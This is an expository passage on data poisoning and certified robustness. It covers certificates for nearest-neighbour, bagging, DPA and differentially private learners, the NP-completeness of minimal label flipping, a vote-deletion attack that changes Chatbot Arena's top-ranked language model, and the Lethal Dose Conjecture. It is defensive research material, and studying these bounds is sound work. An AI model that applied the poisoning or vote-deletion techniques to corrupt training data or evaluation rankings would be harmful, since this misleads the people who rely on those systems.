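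In the film site's nearest-neighbour recommender, subsampling concentrates the power to decide in a few users. The user most like the subscriber decides 5% of the votes alone, and the top three together decide 14.3%. If the site instead let the 100 most similar users vote directly, any three of them would hold only 3% of the votes. With those votes split 45, 35, 10, 6 and 4, B would still lead C by at least 23 to 22 after twelve replacements, so A and B would both stay on the list. The subsampled version guarantees this for only two replacements.

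Jia and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, including a version in which every training image within a fixed distance gets a vote. They adjusted all methods to have similar accuracy without an attack. Against 1,000 arbitrary changes, the fixed-distance version's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points above bagging's and 40.8 points above DPA's. DPA had 2,500 parts and each replacement could affect two of them, so its certified accuracy at that attack size was zero. This implies about 41% for the fixed-distance version and 18% for bagging. However, 15.1 points of the improvement came from considering several test images together, which the bagging certificate did not do.

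A smaller K gave higher accuracy without an attack, but the guarantee weakened faster as m grew. The method also depends on a good measure of similarity. On CIFAR-10, using features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions, raised certified accuracy against 500 changes by 43 points. As with the pretrained network used for bagging, the guarantee then assumes that nobody poisoned CLIP.

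Differentially private training limits the effect of one example more generally. Typical methods cap each example's contribution to every training step and add random noise. In the earlier private subsampling example, replacing one user changes a selection probability by at most a factor of 1.086. After seven replacements, B's probability is at least 0.35/1.086^7, or 0.197, and C's is at most 0.178, so B stays ahead. After eight, C might overtake B.

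The certificate rises from two replacements to seven if the private learner produces the same votes. That is a large assumption for models trained on 50 users, because the privacy noise also makes the models worse. The guarantee also weakens quickly, since the factor applies again for every changed user.

Rose and Oprea trace how these certificates developed. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) certified a private learner's overall accuracy. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) certified individual predictions, using a better analysis of the combined effect of several changed records. Saxena and colleagues use the whole curve of hockey-stick divergences instead of a single factor, which gives better results when training consists of many private steps.

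Other methods follow the training of a particular model in more detail. Rose and Oprea mention work by Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Their method approximates training with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of extremely wide networks, and finds the worst attack by linear programming. Such certificates can be much tighter for the models they cover, but a defender who changes the model may have to redo the analysis.

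Exact answers are also hard to compute. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the problem of finding the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives a chosen input the attacker's label. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely even for such simple models.

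### Upper limits from attacks

The true limit lies between the number of changes that a certificate rules out and the number that a successful attack uses. The gap shows how much a better proof or attack might still tighten these bounds.

To compute a lower limit, Gupta and colleagues split the training data into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. To compute an upper limit, they add many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label, train a classifier and count the original examples it gets wrong. On 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from 11 to 4,256 labels, but the average lower limit was below one on 11 of them. In one case, changing two labels out of more than a thousand was enough to make a linear classifier classify a handwritten 0 as a 4.

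Neither the lower nor the upper limit necessarily holds for ordinary training. The definition requires a classifier that fits every label, but ordinary training allows some errors, so an attacker may need fewer flips than the lower limit. The upper limit may also be too low, because training may not find the classifier the attacker wants. On the digit data, flipping the labels found when computing the upper limit produced the desired prediction only 17% of the time.

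Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small deletions that change a ranked list already in wide use. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score θ_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

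1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

The scores are those that make the observed votes most likely. Huang and colleagues call a leaderboard top-k robust at level α if the set of the k best models stays the same no matter which share α of the votes is deleted.

As with the certificates for lists, the search only needs to compare each model inside the top k with each model outside it. It starts with the most closely matched pairs and stops when it finds one whose order it can change. There are too many possible deletions to test them all, so the search estimates how much each vote contributes to the difference between the two scores. It then deletes the most influential votes, which may involve any pair of models, recomputes the scores exactly and checks whether the order has changed. For about 50,000 votes, checking the top one and the top five took less than three minutes on a laptop processor.

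Deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully designed questions, were notably more robust. Leaderboards with human judges were not consistently more fragile than those with AI judges.

When the search reports that a ranking is fragile, the finding is certain, because recomputing the scores confirms it. A failed search does not prove that a ranking is robust, because the estimate of influence is approximate and the search may miss a better set of votes. The method therefore gives upper limits on robustness but no certificates. The top-k stability of Liang and colleagues permits rare exceptions like the votes the search finds.

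A low certificate is loose only if no small attack exists, as with the recommender that ignores its training data. Suppose instead that a leaderboard used subsampled voting and its two best models were almost tied. The base models would split nearly evenly between the two, so the operator could certify little or nothing for first place. That low certificate would be accurate, because a small attack could change which model ranks first.

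In most systems, both the certificate and the attack search contribute to the gap. The certificate allows for every learning algorithm that fits the votes, including ones nobody would use. The attack search covers only some of the possible attacks, and it often assumes an attacker who knows less or can change less than the certificate allows. Running stronger attacks on a deployed recommender would narrow the gap from above without new theory.

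### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The limit that *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes for every defence would also limit how much a better certificate could gain. For an input whose most likely label is y, let s₀ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts y with a fixed probability such as 0.9. Under the conjecture, an attacker who knows the distribution of clean data can reduce any learner's chance of predicting y to that of a blind guess. For a learner trained on n examples, this would take, on average, at most a constant times n/s₀ insertions and deletions.

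The idea resembles the argument about hit probabilities. If an attacker poisons n/s₀ of the n examples, a random selection of s₀ examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner can rarely gather enough clean evidence. More formally, suppose there are two possible worlds in which the correct labels differ, and let d be the total variation distance between single examples from the two worlds. Distinguishing the worlds with a given reliability takes at least a constant times 1/d examples. An attacker can make n examples from one world look exactly like examples from the other by changing, on average, a share d of them. If the task needs only about 1/d examples, then s₀ is about 1/d, and the attack changes about n/s₀ examples.

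Wang, Levine and Feizi, who proposed the conjecture, proved it for several idealised tasks. In one, the inputs form K clusters and the learner must learn which label belongs to which cluster. Drawing an example from the relevant cluster takes about K random draws, and an attacker can erase this evidence by relabelling that cluster, which is 1/K of the data. In another, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner must memorise each label. They also proved it for classes with normally distributed features. The general conjecture remains unproved.

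As stated, it seems too strong for tasks with noisy labels. Suppose all the training examples answer the same yes-or-no question and 51% of the answers are correct. A learner needs about 4,100 examples to identify the more common answer with probability 0.9. With a million examples, n/s₀ is about 244, but reversing a simple majority takes about 10,000 changed labels because the correct answer leads by 20,000 votes. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the share of correct answers approaches one half, so no constant factor can account for it. The two-world argument does not rule this out, because d is 0.02 here and the task needs far more than 1/d examples.

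This matters for recommendations because one user's ratings are often weak evidence of what another would like. The simple majority vote is equivalent to DPA with one example in each part. Its base models are barely better than chance, yet their vote is extremely hard to overturn. A defender who insists on accurate base models may therefore choose larger subsamples than necessary.

The conjecture also concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture can overstate the damage to overall accuracy, because the examples an attacker must poison for one test input may be useless against another. The limit varies between inputs. A handwritten 1 should withstand more poisoning than an 8 because it is easier to learn. On a film site, recommendations for subscribers with common tastes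 would presumably withstand more too.

Where the conjecture holds, it limits what a defender can gain by relaxing the full-control premise. If the film site's best learner needs about 50 users, the limit is a constant times 20 changes. A unanimous vote already certifies 13 replacements, so a better proof could improve that figure only by a constant factor. Finding a learner that needs fewer examples is more promising. If base models trained on 10 users produced the same votes as those trained on 50, the certificate for A and B would rise from two replacements to 13 with no change to the theory.

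Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this approach by adding altered copies of the training images, a standard way to learn more from little data. Choosing better alterations doubled the certified robustness of DPA on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a traffic-sign dataset, without reducing accuracy. They also used the nearest-neighbour defence, which had seemed much stronger than DPA, to derive a base learner that needs less data. With that learner, DPA was about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence.
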